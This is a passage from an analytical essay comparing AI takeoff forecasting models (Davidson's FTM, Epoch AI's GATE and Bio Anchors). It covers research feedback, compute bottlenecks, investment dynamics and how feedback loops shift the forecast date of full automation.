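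Each further doubling of research input adds at most another 1.4 years. By the range above, automating half of software research doubles research input one to three times, which saves at most 1.4 to 4.2 years. Automating three-quarters doubles it two to six times, which saves at most 2.8 to 8.3 years. The actual saving would be smaller because AI reaches these levels gradually and the head start takes years to build. AI that also helps with hardware research would add to the saving. But software will keep growing faster than before only if research input keeps rising further above its old path, as it does in the FTM while AI takes over more tasks and runs in more copies.

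### When AI does all the research

Once AI does all the research, software efficiency itself determines the amount of research. With a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth of S = c × S^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer, and rapid progress can continue only if the supply of chips keeps growing. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the accelerating case a software singularity and the slowing case a software fizzle.

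Most available estimates imply acceleration, though not by much. *GATE* relies on work by Erdil and colleagues, who found a ratio of λ to β of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. Davidson got the same figure by halving his estimate for image recognition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses Whitfill's estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a ratio of 1.39. The FTM's Monte Carlo analysis, however, uses a range of 0.8 to 5 for software, which includes cases in which progress slows.

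The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. With Whitfill's figures, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took a year, an endless series of doublings would take a little more than four years. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, the values behind *GATE*'s ratio of 1.25, each doubling takes about 95% as long as the last, and the series would take more than 18 years. Physical limits would end the series earlier in either case. Whitfill's λ is also surprisingly high, as it implies that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that λ cannot exceed 1.

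Hardware research exceeds the equivalent threshold by a wider margin. The *Takeoff speeds report* multiplies hardware's return of about 5 by the share of the work that does not need physical equipment, 70%. The result is 3.5, well above the 1 needed for acceleration, though manufacturing delays would still slow progress.

These conditions have a limited effect on the arrival date, because AI that can do all AI research is already close to the FTM's milestone of AI that can do all cognitive work. Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than the wider economy, so AI may do all the research for a short time before it reaches the milestone. Outside that period, the conditions describe what happens after the milestone.

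The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example of how fast that could be. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 years of work, and that the next doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years, by the time AI can do everything. If developers can then run 100 million AI researchers, each as productive as a person, the doubling takes about two weeks by simple division, or roughly a month in Davidson's rounder estimate. This speedup doesn't affect the arrival date, because the milestone has already passed. Only feedback from AI that still falls short of the milestone can change that date.

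The same equation gives the strength of that earlier feedback. If AI performs a fixed share f of the research, doubling software efficiency multiplies research input by 2^f, using the simplest version of the FTM's formula. Growth then keeps accelerating on its own only if f × λ is greater than β. If λ/β is 1.25, AI must perform more than 80% of the research. Below that share, AI still speeds up progress, but progress keeps accelerating only if the number of people, the number of chips or the automated share is also growing. On Davidson's best-guess curve for cognitive tasks in general, AI does not reach 80% until effective compute is within one OOM of the requirement.

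### Whether experiments limit the gain

AI research needs chips as well as human and AI researchers, because developers test their ideas by training and running models. An extra million AI researchers would produce many more ideas without adding any chips to test them on.

Davidson writes in his summary that physical compute for experiments has the same role in the FTM's software research as equipment has in its hardware research. But according to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from computational experiments. If the footnote is right, the FTM may overstate how much AI speeds up software research.

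The best argument for a tight limit is that thinking cannot replace some experiments. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Davidson's work, says sceptics expect the first few thousand AI researchers to do everything that can be done without a long training run or a new chip factory, while the rest sit idle until those are finished. Epoch AI makes a similar case in a passage quoted by Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If research labour and compute are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, acceleration from better software can last only until compute runs short. Epoch adds that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two depend on each other.

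The best argument against such a limit is that better researchers need less compute to learn the same thing. They can choose more informative experiments, test ideas on small models and drop bad ones early. Each efficiency gain also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers some evidence. It uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily they could replace compute with labour. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so AI could speed up its own development without running into a shortage of compute.

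But the paper's conclusion depends on what counts as an experiment. If progress requires tests at the scale of the largest current models, efficiency gains may not help much, because those models keep growing. The paper finds that compute could then remain a bottleneck even after AI has taken over the intellectual work. The available data, especially on research compute and wages, also limit the estimate. None of the four companies can have had anything like a hundredfold increase in research labour without a matching increase in chips, so the data provide little direct evidence about that situation.

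Experiments can determine whether growth is self-sustaining even if they are only moderately important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the return to research (λ/β here), the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. If the return is 1.25 and capabilities rise in proportion to efficiency, a 1% improvement in capabilities must raise research effort by more than 0.8%. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the CES case with ρ = 0, the condition fails if experiment compute has a weight of more than 20%. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used a Cobb-Douglas function for its main model of compute and scientists, but noted that this choice matters because compute will grow faster than the number of scientists.

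To see where the size of ρ matters, suppose that research labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a CES function, and only labour increases. Here ρ describes how well labour and compute replace each other, not how well research tasks replace one another.

| Increase in research labour | Research input, ρ = 0 | Research input, ρ = −0.2 | Research input, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
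| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 times | 4 times |

The limit of 32 is close to Forethought's figure of about 30 for ρ = −0.2. The columns differ enormously when research labour is unlimited, so ρ is crucial to what happens after AI has automated research. They hardly differ when research labour doubles, which AI could make happen well before it automates research.

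The arrival date depends more on experiments having a substantial weight than on the exact value of ρ. In the earlier example, doubling research input saved 1.4 years. If only labour doubles, research input rises by a factor of about 1.4, and the saving falls to 0.6 or 0.7 years for any of these values of ρ. If labour cannot replace experiments at all and compute is already scarcer than labour, extra labour saves no time.

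## AI that draws in more investment

If a shortage of chips limits how much AI can help with research, a larger budget can ease the shortage, and successful AI may attract that money. The FTM and GATE both include this kind of feedback, but spending in the FTM speeds up after AI has become useful, while investors in GATE spend in anticipation, before AI has earned much.

### A trigger and two growth rates

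Davidson models spending on the largest training run as world spending on compute multiplied by the share of that compute that goes into one run. In the FTM, a "wake-up" comes when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on the share roughly triples every year, so a share that began at 0.1% would reach 10% in a little over four years. Once the share reaches its maximum, growth depends on world spending on compute, which doubles about every three years until it reaches a cap.

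Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. By the same estimate, AI could add about $3 trillion a year at the "wake-up", the point when investment in AI starts to grow faster. On his best-guess curve, this happens between 10³⁰ and 10³² effective FLOP, four to six orders of magnitude below the training requirement for AGI.

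AI's progress therefore determines when spending speeds up, but hardly affects how fast it grows afterwards. Davidson set both growth rates by hand. They stay the same however profitable AI becomes, apart from the extra money that a faster-growing economy provides.

The rule has the most effect when the requirement is low, because AI then becomes useful while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and that share has plenty of room to rise suddenly. In a simplified calculation that assumes no help from AI, Davidson finds that effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 once it stops.

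### From compute to output in GATE

GATE starts in 2025, when the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. By default, AI can perform every task in the economy, including physical work, once effective compute reaches 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. *GATE* takes this requirement from Cotra's Bio Anchors, but assumes 2025 algorithms where she assumed 2020 ones. If the compute needed for a given result halves about every year, as the paper estimates, the same FLOP figure is a requirement about 1.5 orders of magnitude higher in GATE than in Bio Anchors.

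AI can perform 10% of tasks at the start. This share stays flat until effective compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁶, then rises by about 15 percentage points per OOM until it reaches 100%. Longer computation on each task can again replace some training. The default settings allow up to 100,000 times more computation per task, which replaces 2.5 OOMs of training compute. A training run of 10³⁴ therefore lets AI perform every task, although the hardest tasks would then be extremely expensive to run.

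GATE uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers". The number of workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs, which ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to about 10²⁴ for the hardest. The starting budget for running AI is 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for 10 trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

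GATE combines the tasks done by people and digital workers using a CES function like the FTM's, with a ρ of −0.65. By default, people who lose a task to AI move to the remaining ones at once. If AI automated 30% of tasks and digital workers were unlimited, the economy would have the equivalent of about 2.5 times the labour that people alone could provide. With the same buildings and machines, output would be about 80% higher.

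### From output to investment

In GATE, an imaginary social planner divides the whole world's output each year between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also divides compute between training and running AI, and aims to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The computer starts with a guess at the whole path of choices and adjusts it until it finds no further improvement.

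GATE's planner discounts the future by 5% a year and values an extra dollar less when people are richer. Suppose full automation, ten years from now, will make everyone's consumption ten times larger. With the model's default preferences, a dollar saved today would have to return about $46 in ten years to be worth the sacrifice, because an extra dollar will matter much less to people by then.

Investment that makes automation arrive sooner is far more attractive. The same planner would accept cutting this year's consumption by about half to bring that tenfold rise forward from ten years away to nine. This is why GATE shows such heavy investment before AI produces much.

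Adjustment costs hold the planner back. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialized equipment, so GATE makes compute more expensive when the stock grows quickly:

cost ÷ value of existing stock = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8

Here x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, and the cost and the value of the stock are both in dollars. Adding 25% costs about twice as much per chip as very slow growth would, adding 50% almost four times as much, and adding 100% ten times as much. About 30% of the stock also wears out each year, so the planner has to keep buying chips just to maintain it.

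Larger budgets can bring the milestone forward even if AI does no research. Raising investment in compute from 0.2% to 10% of world output would buy 50 times as many chips at constant prices, a gain of 1.7 OOMs. If chips became ten times more expensive, the gain would be 0.7 OOMs. With effective compute otherwise growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, the milestone would arrive between 1.4 and 3.4 years sooner. But an economy can make such an increase only once, and after that budgets can grow little faster than output.

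### Whether AI does research in GATE

The FTM models how automating AI research would shorten timelines. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says GATE does too, but GATE has no AI researchers in its equations. Software in GATE follows the earlier research equation, growth of S = a × R^λ ÷ S^β, with a ceiling on progress added. R is now spending on research, λ is 0.14 and β is 0.32. Hardware has an equation of the same form. The exponent of 0.14 is low because a larger research budget buys less than a proportional increase in researchers, and extra researchers bring less than proportional progress.

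AI can therefore speed up research only by raising output, because the planner spends some of the gain on research. This loop is weak because doubling the research budget makes software improve only about 10% faster, and multiplying it by ten only about 38% faster. One reason *GATE* gives for measuring research by spending is that research will come to rely less on human labour. But the exponent on research spending stays at 0.14 however capable AI becomes, whereas in the FTM the AI workforce itself adds to research.

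The model also keeps the productivity of the wider economy constant, apart from the effect of automating tasks. In the model, AI can replace scientists as workers, but it cannot invent a better engine or drug that makes everyone else more productive. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI's later account of the results, Potlogea and Ho (2025) acknowledge that some AI researchers find the model far too conservative. They write that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

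GATE is therefore mainly a model of investment feedback. Any difference between the date it predicts and a threshold model's date is weak evidence of how much AI researchers would speed up AI progress.

### What the model predicts

*GATE* describes the model but gives no default date for full automation. Its announcement says that, even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The AI Futures review gives 2034 for the median settings. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who tried the online version for their podcast, mention 2035 or 2040. They also tested how other settings change the results (*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, 2025).

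The near-term predictions are much bolder. In the default run, output grows by 23% in 2027, and the best level of AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when that share reaches 50% to 70%.

Epoch AI added three optional features to make the model less extreme. The first shows the planner only part of the true return to research, because a company that pays for a discovery rarely keeps all the benefit. The second makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate everything. The third keeps people from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

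| Run | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% of world output goes into AI in 2025, and growth reaches 23% in 2027 | Potlogea and Ho |
| Planner sees a tenth of the return to research | Investment in 2025 barely changes | Potlogea and Ho |
| As above, plus a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | About 15% of world output goes into AI at the start | Potlogea and Ho |
| All three additions | Growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks | Potlogea and Ho |
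| Automation squeezed into 40% of the distance to the requirement, not 55% | The surge in growth comes in 2028, not 2027 | Benzell and Fradkin |
| Highest requirement allowed, 10⁴¹ | Full automation comes after 2050, but growth still reaches 10% in 2030 | Benzell and Fradkin |

The first addition probably has little effect because it reduces the return to research but not the return to buying chips. Uncertainty matters more because it puts the final payoff in doubt. The run with the highest requirement shows that GATE's early boom does not depend on full automation being near. Part of that boom may come from running more digital workers on tasks that AI could already perform.

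### What would pay and what firms will do

The planner's path shows the amount of investment that would benefit the world if GATE's assumptions held. It would also forecast company spending if competition were perfect, investors could see the future, and each investor received the full benefit of what they paid for. The planner can reduce everyone's consumption to pay for chips, but real companies have to raise the money, share the benefits with customers and rivals, and accept the risk that AI will disappoint.

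Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that do not represent its own view of the future. It considers the model more useful for broad patterns than for exact figures.

Benzell and Fradkin each put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Growth that fast would need large gains in nearly every industry, including mining, cleaning and other physical work. Benzell considers a case in which AI can suddenly do any job that does not need a body. If a quarter of all work is of this kind, growth above 20% would require companies to automate practically all of it by 2027, before there was time to build robots for the rest. This is a strong objection to forecasts of such growth in 2027, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do the work.

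Benzell's criticism of how GATE sets investment bears more directly on the arrival date. He wants users to choose the saving rate themselves. A single imaginary person cannot represent countries that disagree, or governments that can borrow heavily to invest. Automation would also move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. And people who expect to be rich soon might save less than GATE assumes, which would slow the investment their expected wealth depends on.

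With a fixed saving rate, investment would rise only as output rose. The feedback would start small, without the huge initial jump, and strengthen as AI automated more work. Users could then run GATE with realistic budgets. But a fixed rate would leave out investors' expectations, which already appear to drive spending.

Benzell would divide the planner's training compute by five because rival laboratories duplicate one another's training runs, and he counts five leading companies. That removes 0.7 OOMs, which he thinks might delay the results by only a year. A race could also lead companies to invest more than the planner would, since each hopes to win the market. Fradkin guesses that underinvestment is the larger problem, because companies that develop general-purpose technologies usually capture only part of the technologies' value.

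Both economists also doubt that one number can describe how well every task substitutes for every other. Benzell argues that the few essential tasks will hold back the economy, even if most tasks are easy to replace. *GATE* acknowledges that substitutability probably varies across tasks and over time, which its single fixed parameter doesn't allow.

Potlogea and Ho accept part of the criticism. They call 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and say the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. But with all three additions switched on, they still find explosive growth (more than 30% a year) around the point of full automation. They conclude that the world is probably underinvesting in AI, though they add that this has to be weighed against the harm AI development could do.

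The gap between GATE's investment figure and the real one is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an error in the model would produce the same gap. The model's growth forecast already suggests that it contains serious errors.

### Spending and revenue so far

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that, after their first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Some of this money is not for AI, and other companies invest in AI too, so the $725 billion total is only a rough guide to world spending on AI.

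AI companies' revenue has grown even faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026) in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The latest figures are less certain. In September, Axios (2026) cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Reuters (2026) cited a single source in reporting that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

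If these reports are right, the two companies together have about $135 billion in annual revenue, less than a twentieth of the $3 trillion that Davidson's estimates imply for the wake-up. Revenue understates what AI could do, because customers keep some of the benefit and many potential customers have yet to adopt it. Even so, investors do not seem to have waited for proof of AI's value on the scale the FTM assumes.

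Spending has also grown faster than the FTM's rule allows. Doubling every three years means growth of 26% a year, or 0.1 OOMs, whereas the four companies plan to raise their spending by 0.25 OOMs in 2026. If that pace is typical of world spending on compute, the FTM's rule understates growth during the present boom. But nobody knows how long the boom will last, and the rule could still be reasonable over a longer period if spending reaches a cap.

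GATE errs in the opposite direction, and by much more. Its $25 trillion for 2025 is about 60 times what the four companies spent that year. Even its more cautious run puts investment at 15% of world output, or about $16 trillion, which is more than 20 times what the companies plan to spend in 2026. Its growth forecast also looks much too high. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so growth would have to rise more than sevenfold almost immediately to reach the forecast 23% in 2027.

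The model gets the order of events right, since investment has run well ahead of revenue. In 2026, the four companies plan to spend more than five times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass 10% of today's world output in about five years, but they would have to raise more than $10 trillion a year.

GATE's date of 2034 depends on a spending boom that was supposed to begin in 2025. The model would give a later date if it used actual budgets and every other setting stayed the same.

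## Changing the structure while holding the requirement fixed

Switching off the feedback loops in a feedback model turns it into a threshold model. If AI can no longer do research, raise output or attract investment, the growth of effective compute depends only on the remaining settings, and the milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement. The structural effect is therefore the number of years by which the arrival date changes when the loops are switched off and everything else is held fixed.

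Suppose effective compute grows by v OOMs a year without AI's help and by m × v with it, where m starts at 1 and rises as AI becomes more useful. Crossing one OOM takes 1/v years in the first run and 1/(m × v) in the second, so

years saved per OOM = (1 ÷ v) × (1 − 1/m)

The structural effect is the total time saved across every OOM between the starting point and the requirement. If v is 0.5 OOMs per year, an OOM normally takes two years. AI that doubles the pace saves one year per OOM, and AI that makes progress ten times faster saves 1.8 years. No time is saved on the OOMs that come before AI is useful. Feedback cannot save more time than the remaining OOMs would have taken without it, so the number of those OOMs often matters more than how fast progress eventually becomes.

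The test requires the modeler to choose how spending grows when the loops are off. In the FTM, spending speeds up when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Without that trigger, budgets would keep growing slowly even as AI became able to do half of all cognitive work. Feedback would then look very powerful, but only because it was being compared with a spending path that nobody would forecast. Cotra's preset budgets, by contrast, rise steeply because she expected investors to be enthusiastic. A fair run without feedback needs a spending path that a forecaster might have chosen. Since forecasters will choose different paths, the effect of changing the structure has no single value, even within one model.

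### The FTM against Bio Anchors

The closest published comparison is Davidson's, between the FTM and Bio Anchors. He compares two models rather than two runs of the same model, but the FTM grew out of Bio Anchors. In a 2023 post about a draft of his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson describes two major changes. In the FTM, software and hardware improve in response to research spending rather than at steady rates, and AI automates some tasks, including research tasks, before it can do everything. Only the second change lets AI affect its own development. A threshold model could include the first, as long as research spending followed a preset path.

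Davidson gives medians of 2043 for full automation in the FTM and 2053 for TAI in Bio Anchors. He raised Cotra's requirements by one order of magnitude because his milestone is harder, and he cut from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used. The higher requirements delay the FTM's median, but the lower probability brings it forward, probably by one to three years judging by the spread of the FTM's dates around it, so the two changes may roughly cancel.

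Davidson also estimates how much the main differences between the models contribute:

- AI that falls short of the milestone speeds up software and hardware research and raises economic output, which brings the date forward by about six years.
- Spending on the largest training run grows faster than in Bio Anchors even without any automation, which brings it forward by about two.
- Running AI for longer on each problem can replace some of the training, which brings his best-guess date forward by about another five.

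These three estimates add up to 13 years, but the medians are only ten years apart. Part of the reason is that other features of the FTM make its dates later. The effects also overlap, because automation can't save years that a larger budget has already saved. Finally, the estimates need not add up to the difference between the medians, which come from thousands of runs with different settings.

Single runs are easier to interpret. With a requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson gives 2050 for Bio Anchors and 2044 for the FTM, before allowing longer computation to replace training. Automation and faster spending should together make the FTM's date eight years earlier, but it is only six years earlier, so the features that slow the FTM down apparently add about two years. Davidson's estimate for automation alone is also six years, but this is a coincidence.

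### Three requirements, three gaps

Davidson repeated the comparison for a lower and a higher requirement.

| Requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors: TAI | FTM: full automation | Years between the dates | Shift as Davidson prints it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 | 5 |
| about 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 | 6 |
| about 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 12 | 8 |

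The last row contains an error, because 2062 and 2050 are 12 years apart, not 8. The *Takeoff speeds report* supports the 2062 date, because it puts growth in Bio Anchors at 0.26 OOMs a year once spending reaches its cap. At that rate, the three OOMs from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ take about 12 years, the gap between 2050 and 2062. So either the shift should be 12 years or the FTM's date should be 2054. Either way, the last row has the largest shift.

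The rows also differ in the gap, which widens from 3 OOMs to 6. As a result, AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes 10³⁰ FLOP in the first row, 10³² in the second and 10³³ in the third. From the first row to the last, the requirement rises a millionfold, but the compute needed for this weaker AI rises only a thousandfold. The table therefore doesn't show the effect of raising the requirement alone.

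The table also understates the shift because the FTM's milestone is harder to reach. The requirements may not match exactly either. The *Takeoff speeds report* gets 10³⁶ by adding one OOM to Bio Anchors' median of 10³⁵ for TAI, and the Bio Anchors date in the middle row, 2050, is Cotra's rounded median. If the Bio Anchors column gives the year when developers can afford TAI at a tenth of the compute shown, a strict comparison would move its dates about three years later, or nearly four after spending reaches its cap. The middle shift would then be about nine years instead of six.

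### Eight years, twelve years and five

A second set of results comes closer to a real test because most of them come from a single model. Davidson calculated how long effective compute would take to grow by 4 OOMs, the gap between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. He began with a toy model of rising human investment, then used the FTM's more detailed treatment of investment, and finally added automation.

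| Projection | Time to cross 4 OOMs | Average pace, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, human investment only | about 8 years | 0.5 |
| FTM, human investment only | about 12 years | 0.33 |
| FTM with automation | about 5 years | 0.8 |
| Bio Anchors, before spending reaches its cap | about 11 years | 0.36 |
| Bio Anchors, afterwards | about 15 years | 0.26 |

The fall from 12 years to 5 is the best published estimate of the structural effect. Both runs use the same requirement, gap and rules for human investment, and differ only in AI's contribution. AI makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster, which by the formula above saves 60% of the original time, or about seven years.

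That saving is in the length of the crossing. The saving on the arrival date should be close to it, because AI that can do less than 20% of tasks adds little to research, and anything it does add would make the saving on the date slightly larger. Davidson's separate estimate of six years for the same mechanism agrees about as closely as can be expected from rounded figures.

The run without automation still includes one form of investment feedback, so it is not quite a threshold model. Investment accelerates when AI becomes able to do enough tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. Davidson describes this case as a world that builds AI systems only for demonstrations. Seven years is therefore an estimate of the time automation saves when both runs include this feedback.

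The number of years AI appears to save depends heavily on the comparison. Comparing the full FTM with the toy model suggests that AI saves only three years, because the toy model leaves out obstacles that the FTM includes. Against Bio Anchors' two speeds, the saving is six or ten years. Without automation, the FTM falls between those two speeds, nearer the faster one, so Davidson's detailed treatment of human investment gives almost the same result as Cotra's simpler extrapolation.

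### Why responsive research is slower at first

Modeling research in more detail lengthened the crossing from 8 years to 12. Davidson expects investment to rise quickly, which should speed up progress, but the FTM also includes factors that delay the effect of that spending, especially for hardware.

Hardware in the FTM depends on all the research done so far. Spending on chip research grew by only about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020, more slowly than in earlier decades, so growth in the accumulated total has been slowing. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore predicts that gains in FLOP per dollar will keep slowing until investors recognize AI's potential, whereas Bio Anchors continues the past trend.

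Davidson assumes that annual spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year once investment accelerates. If accumulated research grew that fast, FLOP per dollar would double roughly every nine months. But accumulated research grows at only about 5% a year at first, and its growth rate takes around eight years to pass 10%. Over those eight years, growth in FLOP per dollar rises from about 26% a year to a little over 50%, still well short of its eventual 88%. With automation, the whole crossing is over in five years, so much of the benefit of extra human spending on hardware would come too late to affect the date.

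Manufacturing lags and duplicated research add to the delay, and the returns to hardware research fall as chips approach physical limits. Software has less of this problem because its research spending was already growing by about 20% a year, and that rate rises only to 25%. As a result, software efficiency grows by 31% a year, barely above the 28% in Bio Anchors.

Davidson worries that the hardware forecast is too cautious. Companies might double their research budgets in a single jump, which would shorten the lag and could considerably shorten the crossing. But he doubts that the industry could make good use of so much money at once.

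The acceleration comes from automation, and most of it comes very late. For his Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson reports how fast software and hardware are improving at different times before full automation. The last column converts his doubling times into OOMs per year and adds the two rates. The sum is approximate because he calculated each median separately.

| Time before full automation | Software efficiency doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Combined growth, OOMs a year |
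|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 0.20 |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 0.24 |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 2.5 |

In Bio Anchors, software and hardware together contribute about 0.24 OOMs a year until they near their ceilings. In the typical FTM run, progress is slower than that ten years before full automation, matches it about five years before, and is ten times as fast one year before.

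Making research respond to its inputs therefore has opposing effects on the forecast date. Diminishing returns and delays slow progress while people do most of the work, but automation more than offsets that slowdown near the end. If automation never came, or came too late to matter, the FTM could give a later date than a model that only extends past trends.

### Why a wider gap brings the milestone forward

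The requirement sets the top of the FLOP range in which AI substantially helps developers, and the effective FLOP gap determines how far below that the range begins. If the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, narrowing the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 raises the FLOP needed for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks from 10³² to 10³⁴, so developers have to cover two more OOMs with very little help from AI.

A wider gap lengthens the transition from partial to full automation, because AI has to improve more after it becomes useful. But the transition still ends sooner, because it starts much earlier. Davidson tried different settings and found that, with the requirement fixed, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the transition by two years delays full automation by three years.

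The average speeds from the ablation explain this result fairly well. Effective compute grows by about 0.33 OOMs a year without automation and by 0.8 with it. At 0.8 OOMs a year, a transition two years shorter means a gap 1.6 OOMs narrower. Those 1.6 OOMs now come before AI helps much, and at 0.33 OOMs a year they take 4.8 years. So AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives almost five years later, the transition takes two years less, and full automation comes about three years later.

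On these figures, each OOM of gap saves 1.75 years, because an OOM takes 3 years unaided and 1.25 years with AI's help. A gap of 3 OOMs would save about five years, a gap of 4 would save seven, and a gap of 6 would save ten or eleven. The savings for 3 and 4 OOMs are close to the shifts of five and six years in Davidson's table of requirements. The saving for 6 OOMs falls between the 8 years he prints and the 12 that his dates imply. Growth in Bio Anchors is slower than 0.33 OOMs a year by the 2050s, so each OOM of gap saves more time there, which makes 12 seem somewhat more likely than 8.

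Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. At 1.75 years per OOM, that range gives a structural effect of about 2 to 14 years, so the gap is a major source of uncertainty about the effect of feedback. The ends of the range are less reliable than the middle, because the average speeds come from a run with a gap of 4 OOMs.

The evidence for a narrow gap comes largely from brains. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If that difference is enough to get from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, a model might need to be only three times larger, which takes about ten times as much training compute. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with roughly five more IQ points. Extending this relationship to a brain ten times larger, which Davidson calls a heroic extrapolation, gives more than 100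 extra points and suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

There is also a practical argument for a narrow gap. A job's tasks are hard to separate, so AI that can do a fifth of them may not be much use until a company reorganizes the work. If AI improves quickly, companies may not have time to reorganize before it can do whole jobs, so they might partly automate only a few.

The gap could be wide because AI's abilities are so uneven. Calculators have long been better at arithmetic than any person without being close to human intelligence in other respects. AI has an advantage on tasks that have plenty of training data, depend on memory or have answers that are easy to check, and it may master these long before the rest. When Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the performance of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks, the last benchmark took about four or five orders of magnitude more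 training compute to come within reach than the first. Work across the whole economy is more varied than a set of language tests, so the true gap could be wider.

The comparisons with brains leave out this unevenness because they measure intelligence on a single scale. That is a good reason to give them less weight and to doubt gaps of only one or two orders of magnitude.

### Why late dates move most

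Feedback should save the most time when the requirement is high, partly because the gap is then likely to be wider. A low requirement limits how wide the gap can be. Existing AI could not yet do 20% of cognitive tasks when Davidson was writing, so the gap had to start some way above the largest training run at the time, and with a low requirement it had to end not far beyond that. For a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson's best guess for the gap is two or three orders of magnitude.

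For a requirement of 10³⁸ or more, he guesses five or six. AGI would probably need that much compute only if it had to learn from tasks that take months or years to complete. AI could still learn many valuable tasks from examples that take seconds. Going from one-second tasks to one-year tasks multiplies the training compute for a model of the same size by about 30 million, or 7.5 OOMs. AI could therefore contribute to research and the economy for a long time before it could do everything.

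Without feedback, progress also slows once spending reaches its cap, so AI saves more time on each OOM it helps to cross after that. In Davidson's table, raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁶ delays the Bio Anchors date by seven years, and raising it again to 10³⁹ adds another 12. If the FTM's printed dates are right, each step delays its date by only six years. The gap between the two models then grows from five years at the lowest requirement to 12 at the highest, and the FTM's dates span 12 years, compared with 19 for Bio Anchors.

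The work raised Davidson's probability that AGI will arrive by 2060 because it included feedback. In a threshold model, a high enough requirement is sufficient to put AGI beyond that date. In a feedback model, AGI arrives that late only if it is also true that nobody builds AI by about 2040 that is good enough to attract the investment and do the research needed to reach AGI in another two decades. Building that less capable AI may be feasible even if AGI itself is extremely hard.

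The argument depends on the gap being wide, though. If the requirement is high and the gap is narrow, AI is of little use until developers have almost met the requirement, and by then feedback can save few years. Poor returns to research could have a similar effect, since AI might do a great deal of work without bringing the milestone much closer. Research will also slow when its share of output stops rising.

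### Which years belong to the structure

The six years saved by AI below the milestone are the only difference Davidson lists that clearly comes from the model's structure. Bio Anchors cannot represent this saving, whatever values a forecaster enters. Most of it probably comes from research feedback rather than economic growth. Automation overtakes rising human effort in research when AI performs about a quarter of the tasks, but the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that it does not overtake human investment in the supply of computing power until AI performs about 45%.

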